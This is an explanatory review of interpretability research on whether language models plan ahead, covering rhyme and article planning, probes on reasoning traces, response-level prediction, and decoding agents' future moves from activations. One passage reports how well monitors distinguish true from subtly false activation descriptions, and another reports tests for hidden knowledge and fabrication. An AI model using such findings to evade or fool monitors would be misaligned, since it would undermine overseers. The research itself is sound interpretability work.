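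The simplest task prompts the model with "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model needs to already represent "accountant" internally. In a second task, the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, and in a third, between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

All five models wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an", while the two smallest always wrote "a". On the counting task, smaller models could calculate the answer and still wrote "there are 1 dog", so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures.

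Features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying the features by five corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on cases that needed "a", which the models tend to write by default.

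One objection is that the direction for "accountant" might lie close to the direction for "an" and so raise the probability of "an" without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they also found planning. The Spanish task was less successful.

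Longer plans were rare. The researchers had the models complete 985 couplets, and the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. The features behind these rhymes suggest that the model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that track position in the line cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

To test for planning directly, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, which shows forward planning. The words leading to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. With the boost still on, the model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original second line as from the rewritten one.

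The larger models had a few exceptions, in which features promoted a specific word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features partway through short stories, the larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to fit. These look like plans that cover a few words rather than a whole line.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

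Information about the rhyme must be present at the last word of the first line, since that word determines the rhyme. If a model also uses this information at the line break, as Haiku seems to, it has moved the information there before starting to write the second line. Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from one prompt into the other and counted how often the completion then rhymed with the first prompt's word.

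Replacing the hidden states of every layer at the last word worked in 75% to 85% of samples for the largest model of each family. Replacing them at the line break worked in 67% of samples for Gemma-3-27B and in no more than 7% for any other model. Replacing one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B showed that the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, where replacements at the last word stop having much effect and replacements at the line break start to have one.

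Five attention heads carry out most of this transfer. By passing the other rhyme through these heads alone, Ma and Rui changed the output in 57% of samples, compared with 63% for the best replacement of the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so its confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%). Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, not whether the words before it changed to suit it.

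Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, covered more models, 23 in all, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding a vector at a single token:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ is the average hidden state at that token over 85 lines ending in the new rhyme, and $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ is the same average for the old rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

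Patching at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Patching at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result at the last word is less informative because patching there, like patching at the word "heat" in the kitchen example, is close to changing the word itself. It therefore doesn't show that the model had chosen an ending before it began.

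Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the ending. If the model had not planned the rhyme while writing the second line, the remaining words would contain no hint of it, and the model would produce the original rhyme only by chance. All the models produced it more often than that. Subject matter could explain part of this, since lines ending in "night" or "light" tend to share a topic. But when the models completed lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme at similar rates, even though the first lines had been written for a different one.

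They found a similar effect in question answering. In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" shifted the article from "an" to "a" before the model reached the noun.

### Features that happen to be useful later

Information about a later word may be what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb, a by-product of predicting the next token, rather than the result of pre-caching.

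In GPT-2, they measured an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, which removes the incentive to prepare for later tokens. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33, so with breadcrumbs alone, the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text and worse later, which is consistent with a small role for pre-caching.

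Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, 2.53 against 3.29. They also studied individual features in Gemma 2 2B, where retraining would have been too expensive. They removed a feature at position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the resulting change in the model's prediction for each later token $j$. The ratio

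$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high if the feature matters mainly for tokens after the next one, as a pre-cached feature should. Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. It relied less on features with a high $Q$ than on those that help with the next token, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

This is good evidence about average text, but it could easily miss planning that occurs only when a task requires it. Ma and Rui found the same contrast with their probes, which predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did in general text, but could predict the rhyme in couplets from about that distance. Features with extreme values of $Q$, high or low, were also unusually likely to be related to code and formal structure.

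A feature can fit both the breadcrumbs account, which concerns why training produced it, and the criteria for planning, which concern what it does. The "accountant" feature helps to predict "an", the next token, so a model could learn it even under myopic training, yet it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* even requires a plan to affect the next token.

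Intervention experiments can show that the model uses the information and that it shapes the words leading to the target, but showing that training put it there for that purpose would take training experiments like those of Wu and colleagues. Haiku's "rabbit" feature is a better candidate for pre-caching than "accountant", since it presumably does little to predict "His", the first word of the line. However, Lindsey and colleagues didn't retrain Haiku to test this.

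### Why the couplet studies disagree

The experiments on couplets look contradictory partly because they count different things as planning.

| Study | Models | Evidence required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a candidate word affect the ending and the words before it | Candidate words found in about half of poems |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Removing a feature for a specific later word also changes the next word | No planning in the carrot couplet |
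| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | A representation causes the ending and a context that suits it | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Steering changes the rhyme, and the rest of the line hints at it | Some planning in every model |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Patching at the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |

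Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen3 models, so the criterion probably explains most of their disagreement over backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so even a slight hint in the last few words could raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during their test, which may have hidden a small contribution from the context. Both results fit a model that adjusts the last phrase of a line but doesn't build the whole line around its ending. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward and usually affect the output towards the end of the line.

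Model size explains the results on "a" and "an" within the Qwen-3 family, but it can't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B uses it and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B uses it, but they didn't test any Gemma 2 model, so their finding is compatible with that of Maar and colleagues. Tokenization isn't a sufficient explanation either, since Gemma-3-12B splits text the same way as the 27B model and shows no effect. Something in the architecture or training of certain Gemma models may be responsible, but nobody has identified it.

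How much a model plans also depends on the task. Qwen-3 14B plans for "accountant" but hardly for a whole line, and Gemma-2-2B plans in some programs but not in the carrot couplet. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in the training text. Haiku is still an outlier. No one has run the same test on Haiku and an open model, so its apparently longer plans could come from its training, its size, or the more detailed set of features available to Anthropic.

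### What a planned line leaves open about agents

None of these experiments shows that a language model agent keeps a plan from one step to the next. They test planning over short distances, such as the gap of about eight tokens between the line break and the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets. Researchers who probe whole reasoning traces look much further ahead, but the model still writes all of that text itself. Between steps, an agent reads an observation that it didn't write and often couldn't predict.

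The rhyme word also stays in the context while the model writes the second line, and most of the open models seem to get the rhyme from that word throughout the line, much as the apple agent rereads "heat it" in its first thought.

In some of the tests, steering may affect the last word by changing the words before it. If steering at the line break makes Haiku write "bathed in a golden", then "light" follows partly from those new words. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this in their first test by measuring the probability of the last word without letting Haiku rewrite the line. That test is evidence that a chosen word can persist through activations alone, but only within one line of verse.

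The experiments also don't show how a model revises a plan. Researchers made Haiku switch from "rabbit" to "habit" by suppressing a feature; Haiku hadn't learned anything that made "rabbit" unsuitable. An agent that finds a bowl in the microwave has to detect the problem itself and then repair or replace a plan that may involve several actions.

The type of training may affect how much a model plans. During pre-training, a model always receives the correct previous token, so wrongly predicting "a" before "accountant" doesn't affect the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan, but they didn't test this.

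## How far ahead hidden states reach during written reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that can run to thousands of tokens, before they answer. A model might choose most of its reasoning steps before it writes the first sentence and hold them in its activations, or it might work out each step only when it gets there. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because some looked for the final answer in the early hidden states, while others looked for the next few words, the length of the response or the topic of the next paragraph.

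### A probe aimed at the rest of the reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens that can predict several properties of the reasoning still to come. It takes the hidden state $H$ at one token and one layer and computes

$$\tilde H = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((H + E_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde H L)$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the hidden state from 5,120 numbers, in the larger of Xu and colleagues' two models, to 256, and $B$ expands it again. This kind of bottleneck is called a low-rank adapter. GeLU is a simple nonlinear function applied between $A$ and $B$. The model itself uses the matrix $L$ to turn its last hidden state into a score for every token, and they left $L$ unchanged. The vector $E_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead the adapter should predict.

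They trained a separate Tele-Lens adapter for each layer and each of three targets. The first target was each of the next eight tokens. For the second, the total length of the reasoning, they replaced the token scores with a single number. For the third, the final answer, they dropped $E_\delta$ and had the adapter choose among 20 answer tokens, such as option letters and "even" or "odd". For the larger model, $A$ and $B$ contain about 2.6 million parameters, compared with 160 in the smallest Sokoban probes. A probe this flexible is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds.

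Of the 12 tasks, three need an explicit procedure, five are in mathematics and logic, and four mostly test knowledge or reading. The two models were Qwen3-32B, used as released, and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote about 1,300 characters of reasoning on average, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, and followed more regular routines. Xu and colleagues treat the trained model as an upper bound on the planning a probe could find, although it is much smaller than Qwen3-32B.

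### Parity and the last digit

In the Parity task, the model receives a string of 5 to 100 digits and must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 46.8% right, no better than guessing. With reasoning it got 80.9%, and the trained model got 98.3%. The models typically go through the digits one at a time and keep a running count.

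Xu and colleagues checked the answer probe right after the model counted each of the last few digits. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the answer a probability of 0.51 in both models. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. Another task, Cycle, lists the links of a network and asks whether a path connects two points. In this task, the answer became readable only when the written reasoning had followed a complete path or gone all the way around a loop.

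These results are good evidence that the models had not worked out the answer in advance, but weaker evidence about whether they had planned the procedure. In the two Parity examples that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit fills 18 of 41 places and 9 of 14. When about half the digits are targets, each remaining digit has a roughly even chance of changing the answer, so even a perfect running count would predict the final answer barely better than chance until the end. A model could have settled on the whole procedure (go through the digits, keep a count, say whether it is even) and still produced the same flat line at 50%.

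Predicting later tokens comes closer to testing whether hidden states encode the path the reasoning will take. For the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. The decline came later on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B, especially on those two tasks. The test covers only eight tokens, which is shorter than most sentences. It shows that the exact words mostly can't be read from hidden states far in advance, but a model's next step can be determined before its wording is.

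A model with an outline of its reasoning might also have some information about how long the reasoning will be. On most tasks, the early hidden states predicted this length poorly. The exceptions were Parity and Subsum, a task about finding the largest sum in a list of numbers. In both, a longer input usually leads to longer reasoning, so the probe needed only the length of the input. The probe failed on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on how many links separate the two points, which the model discovers by following them.

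### Early guesses on easier questions

On questions that depend on knowledge, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose within the first few tokens of the reasoning. This was true of both the commonsense dataset CSQA and the general knowledge test MMLU. One CSQA question, for example, is about what trees are more likely to do in a drought, and "burn" is one of the options.

On almost every task, the best early probe was less accurate than the model's direct answers, and those were usually less accurate than its answers after reasoning. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 78.8% on MMLU when answering directly and 91.4% after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects a gist from pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

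The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. When a model answers directly, it uses its whole network to compute the answer at the token where the answer is due. The probe reads a single layer at a point where the model is about to write something else, so its accuracy could be lower whether or not the information came from a plan. A safer conclusion is that the early states contain some information about the answer, but less than the model could produce if asked for it.

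The answer probe can still be used to shorten reasoning. In one test, each model wrote five tokens of reasoning and then skipped the rest if the probe was confident enough. With a strict confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CSQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Its accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points, though it skipped only 2.8% of its reasoning overall.

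In the trained model, the probe's most confident readings were usually near the end of the reasoning. Average confidence at the best five positions distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best measure that averaged over the whole text. These results are weak evidence about commitment points, the places after which a model's answer no longer changes, because a probe can become confident before or after the model settles on an answer.

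### What can be predicted before the response begins

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and concluded that models plan at least part of their response in advance. The probes predicted six attributes:

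- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model introduces into a story
- the option it chooses after giving a reason
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim is correct

The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. In the chat models, the probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values. The probes for the other attributes did better than chance. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, such as a different collection of maths problems, though less accurately. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probe.

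Xu and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by distinguishing a coarse signal from a precise plan. A probe may predict the length or type of a response even if the model's hidden states don't encode the steps it will write. This explanation fits several of the six attributes well. A model presumably doesn't plan to give a wrong answer, so a probe that predicts errors has probably picked up the difficulty of the question. Maths problems with more quantities usually need more steps, so a probe that predicts the number of steps may have picked up the number of quantities.

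The animal in the story is a better candidate for a plan, because the model has to choose it. But the chat models continued the story for only one sentence, and the opening line may already suggest an animal. In the multiple-choice task, they gave their reason in "one short sentence" before choosing. These distances are closer to those in rhyming couplets than to those in a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

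Dong and colleagues compared these predictions with random guessing. Comparing them with a classifier that reads only the words of the prompt would show how much the hidden states add.

The two studies also generated text differently. Dong and colleagues had their models always pick the most probable token, so the prompt determined the whole response. Xu and colleagues studied much longer texts generated with random sampling. A hidden state at the start cannot contain the results of later random choices, so part of the disagreement about length may come from sampling rather than from how much the models plan. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require running both kinds of probe on the same responses and comparing them with a good text baseline.

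Dong and colleagues also tested their probes partway through responses, in the tasks about story animals and correct answers. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, concentrates on local wording, and then returns to a clearer plan. However, they had trained these probes on the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing. They leave open whether any of this information influences the response.

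### Measuring shared information instead of a chosen attribute

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, didn't choose a property to predict. They measured how much information the hidden states at the prompt share with those at later tokens. They first trained a network to compress each group of hidden states into one code from a fixed list. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information

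$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the code for one group of states and $Z_B$ the code for another. If the codes are unrelated, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)\,p(b)$ and the result is zero. The more one code reduces uncertainty about the other, the higher the result.

To measure the planning horizon, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used $Z_A$ to summarise every hidden state in the prompt except those in the last layer, and $Z_B$ to summarise the last-layer state from which the model predicts a particular later token. They divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so the curves show how quickly the shared information falls with distance, but their heights can't be compared across tasks.

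The models were small transformers trained specifically for each task, and they wrote no chain of thought. When the task was to continue strings generated by an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the start of the output. The information stayed high across the path when the task was to find a path through a network whose links appeared in random order in the prompt. For paths with two intermediate points, the prompt states carried more information about the second than about the first, which could mean that the model worked backward from the goal.

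Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task. Some of that difference may come from how predictable the tasks are. A grammar allows many valid continuations, and each new token narrows what can follow, so the prompt determines little about the tenth token. In the path task, the prompt contains everything needed to find the whole path. Even a model that used all the available information in both tasks would have a shorter measured horizon in the grammar task.

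Another experiment tested whether a model retains a correct path that it doesn't take. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with either. For problems the model solved, the table shows the ratio of the information the prompt states had about the unused correct path to the information they had about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means they had more information about the unused path.

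| Training | Short paths, ratio | Short paths, accuracy | Long paths, ratio | Long paths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratios suggest that the models retain information about alternatives, though much less clearly on long paths. A model can retain an alternative without comparing it with the chosen path, because a search outward from the start or backward from the goal will come across both correct paths. Mutual information also can't show whether the model would switch to the other path if the first became blocked, which is what matters for revision.

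Training models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference, even though it directly rewards looking further ahead. In a separate eight-layer model trained on web text, states in the last layers and at the most recent positions carried the most information about the next token. Earlier text still contributed, but the last position accounted for most of the information in the final 16 tokens.

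### Positions in a proof

In reasoning, one conclusion often supports several later ones. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states encode these dependencies. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points connected by arrows that never form a loop. Here each point is a statement in a proof, and an arrow runs from a premise to the conclusion it supports.

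In one example from Zhong and colleagues, Fiona is cold. Under the rules, cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. "Fiona is green" therefore directly supports the final conclusion, that she is nice, but it also begins a longer chain to that conclusion through "young", "smart" and "red". Zhong and colleagues define a statement's depth by its longest route to the conclusion, which puts "green" near the start of the proof.

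The model received the facts and rules, followed by a single statement from the proof. Linear probes used its hidden states, averaged over the tokens of that statement, to predict the statement's depth, its distance from other statements and whether an arrow connected it to them. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes worked best around layer 25. They did much better than probes applied to the statement without the facts and rules, and better than a baseline that used only word counts.

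This is evidence that the model can place a statement within a proof before it has written any reasoning. But the researchers supplied the statement, so the hidden states at "Fiona is smart" could show where it belongs even if the model hadn't represented it before seeing it. Some of the signal may also come from simple text matching, since starting facts, unlike derived conclusions, appear word for word in the prompt.

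The researchers also probed the model while it wrote its own reasoning, sometimes adding the missing statements and sometimes using only those it had already written. The dependencies became easier to decode in runs that ended with the right answer, but stayed about as hard to decode in runs that ended with a wrong one. The text may partly explain this difference, because a successful run is likely to contain more of the correct proof by that point.

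To test for a causal effect, Zhong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write 384 tokens, then slightly changed the hidden states at the proof statements it had mentioned to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct graph. On 121 problems the model had originally got wrong, with three new attempts each, the number of correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363. With further changes at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, it reached 73. Results on problems the model had originally solved hardly changed.

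The steered and unsteered runs started from the same 384 tokens, so the first result shows that changing the activations affected the answers in a way the existing text can't explain. The gain was small, at 16 more correct answers. The result doesn't show that the change replaced a wrong route the model had planned, because the researchers used the correct proof to choose the change and may have given the model new information about the solution. Comparing these results with those from random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the graph.

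### Recovering the next paragraph

A paragraph break is a useful place to look for a plan, since the topic of the next paragraph often matters well before the model has written any of it. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from hidden states at these breaks, mainly using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

One method copied the hidden states at a paragraph break into another run of the same model. That run had only a paragraph break as its context, so anything it wrote about the original subject had to come from the copied states. The other method trained a linear map from the hidden states to a 1,024-number representation of the coming paragraph. A separate model, SONAR, then converted this representation into text.

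The researchers scored the recovered text by its similarity to the original paragraph, where identical passages would score 1.

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with an empty context | 0.20 |
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| Model given only the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Model given all the preceding text | 0.82 |

The linear map recovered the general subject more often, but copied states recovered more detail. A language model acting as judge found that 76% of the paragraphs from the linear map were at least in a related subject area, compared with 43% of those from copied states. Only 3% of the paragraphs from the linear map shared a moderate amount of detail with the original, compared with 15% of those from copied states.

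Hidden states that represented only the current subject could still do better than an empty context at reconstructing the next paragraph, because a text about volcanoes usually stays on volcanoes. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore tested Gemma-2-9B on 20 pairs of contrasting topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They copied hidden states from tokens around the break between topics and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second topic. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

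They interpret this as moderate evidence that the model mostly concentrates on the current paragraph. But copying a hidden state from the middle of a sentence is likely to make the model continue that sentence, so a plan for the next paragraph could be present without appearing in the output. The result at the paragraph break is easier to interpret, because the model has to write the next paragraph at that point.

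Another experiment tested which layers most affect the next paragraph's topic. The prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The researchers combined the lower layers' states at the paragraph break from one version with the upper layers' states from the other, then decoded the result. Layers between about 60% and 80% of the way through the network had the largest effect. This shows where the model makes the topic available at the break, much as Gemma-3-27B moves information about a rhyme to the end of a line. It doesn't show the model choosing the topic, because the prompt had already named it.

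Looking further ahead gave weaker results. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map to recover an outline of the whole response from a 3-billion-parameter model's hidden states just after the prompt. The outline's subject matched that of the actual response at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the response. In this model, the subject of a response is much easier to recover than the sequence of its points.

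### Descriptions of activations in words

Natural language autoencoders produce a description of what an activation contains, whether or not it concerns the text that comes next. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only $z$ and tries to recover $h$. Training reduces the average squared error

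$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It is attractive for studying agents because, unlike a probe, it needs no list of possible plans.

Existing evaluations mostly address other questions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, the influence of a misleading hint, or an unacknowledged fabrication. All its measures improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Research on a "global workspace" in language models is also about information that a model can put into words. The shopping plan in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is an introductory example of human thought, not evidence of a plan in a model.

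The main difficulty is that the descriptions can contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims in them about the text the model had read, and further training didn't make these claims less frequent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A method that accounts for the range of activations that could fit a description kept the gain in usefulness and added fewer unsupported details than standard training did.

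*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a monitor can use these descriptions to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. The monitor picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It did so only 56% to 64% of the time when the false account was a fluent alternative that changed one, two or four claims about the same activation, where guessing would give 50%. A description of the apple agent's activations could therefore be right about the apple and the need to heat it, but wrong about whether the agent will use the microwave or the stove.

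## Predicting an agent's later actions and edits from its activations

Researchers can label an agent's hidden states with the recorded actions it took later in the run. This is easier than labelling free text, because it is clear whether an agent took a particular action, such as moving left at its fourth step.

Two studies from 2026 applied this idea to language model agents, one in small mazes and one in real software projects. Both found hidden states that predict something about later steps. A plan would explain this, but so would simpler information, such as where the goal is or how hard the task is.

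### An early test with coloured blocks

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this experiment with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges piles of coloured blocks one at a time. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, and the longest plans have six steps. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the missing word in lines such as "pick-up ___". The models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans without a mistake, and the researchers kept 400 correct plans for analysis.

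They then trained probes to predict the answers at later steps. In Llama-2, a linear probe at the first step predicted the answer at the sixth with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with about 0.17 for guessing among six colours. Accuracy increased as the sixth step came closer. The test set contained only about 80 plans, and 0.51 is the best result from several probes, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

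The prompt describes both the starting piles and the goal. If the last step puts the gray block on the black one, the goal includes "gray on black", and a probe could partly rely on that to predict the step. Men and colleagues also tested only puzzles that had a single best solution and that the model had solved. The model's later action therefore always matched the correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a probe detects a plan or facts about the puzzle.

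To test causation, they stopped the model from attending to the colours in its earlier steps, then made one step visible again. In Vicuna, making the second step visible raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They interpret this as evidence that the model isn't greedy, meaning it prepares for more than the next step. But those colours also show which blocks have already moved, and a model would need that information even without a plan.

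### The map inside GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square. The grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and in layout from no inner walls to a full maze. At each step the model read the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose to move up, down, left or right. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest.

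The researchers first tested whether the model's activations encode the grid's layout. They took hidden states from the last three tokens before the reasoning began and from the equivalent tokens after it ended. These tokens only mark boundaries between parts of the text and do not themselves describe the grid. A probe received a hidden state and the coordinates $(x, y)$ of one cell, and predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A fifth label marked positions outside the smaller grids. Running the probe on every cell produced a complete map.

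On 11×11 grids, a small neural network labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it did worse on walls. Its single best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was, on average, less than two cells off.

Arghal and colleagues then computed the shortest paths on the decoded map and found that 82.5% of the agent's moves followed one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

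The comparison needs a baseline of maps with random errors of the same size as the decoded map's. In open space, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a map with the goal slightly out of place can make a bad move look good by accident. The baseline would show how often this happens. The real grid also accounts for more of the agent's moves than the decoded map does, about 87% on average over the five grid sizes.

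The map describes the present position, but an agent could use it to choose one move at a time without planning any further.

### Ten moves predicted at once

To look for a plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same three tokens. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the hidden states at these tokens, the decoder computes

$$\tilde h_i = \mathrm{LN}(W h_i), \qquad p(a_t \mid h_1, h_2, h_3) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o z_t)$$

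The matrix $W$ reduces each hidden state from 2,880 numbers to 1,024, and LN rescales the result. The decoder is a small transformer with ten learned vectors, one for each future move. Each vector attends to the three reduced hidden states. The vector for move $t$ becomes $z_t$, which $W_o$ converts into scores for the four directions.

The decoder outputs all ten moves together, so it can't base later predictions on earlier ones. A decoder that predicted the moves one after another could follow "right, right" with another "right" because agents often walk in straight lines, even if the hidden states contained nothing about the third move. It could therefore produce a sensible route that the model had never represented.

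The researchers trained the decoder on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others. They counted a prediction of the first $N$ moves as correct only if every move was right. The best decoder, which had two layers, predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy from the hidden states before reasoning and 66.49% from those after it. The states after reasoning also gave better predictions of the first two, three and four moves. For five or more moves, the states before reasoning gave better predictions, with accuracies of 7.3% for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven.

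They compared these results with random guessing. A random guess at five moves is right with probability

$$0.25^5 = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

so 7.3% is about 75 times better than chance. But random guesses include sequences such as "left, right, left, right, left", which an agent heading for a goal would almost never produce. A fairer baseline would pick one direction and repeat it. There is no previous move at the start of a run, so this baseline could take the decoder's guess for the first move and use it for all five.

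A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how often a decoder would get all five moves right if it predicted only the first move and repeated it. If the agent continues in the same direction with probability $r$ at each move, whether or not the first guess was right, the probability is $0.415 \times r^4$. This matches the real decoder's 7.3% when $r$ is about 0.65. That rate is plausible in a grid with few walls, though it would be lower in a maze.

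Predicting the moves all at once doesn't solve this problem. If the hidden states encode that the goal is far to the right, each of the ten vectors can independently use that information to output "right". The predictions would then look like a route even though the model had represented only the goal's direction.

Arghal and colleagues interpret the reversal at five moves as a shift in what the model represents, from a broad plan before reasoning to the next move afterwards. The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, which fits this interpretation. However, 7.3% of 300 runs is at most about 22 runs, and the average run had only 4.93 moves, so many runs were too short to properly test five or more moves. The reversal could also occur because the goal's direction, which helps predict a long straight walk, becomes harder to decode once the model has settled on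 its next move.

They also checked whether the decoder was solving the maze by itself. If it were, a larger decoder should do better, but a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one. This suggests the decoder wasn't solving the maze, but it isn't decisive, since a larger decoder can also do worse by overfitting the 3,000 training runs.

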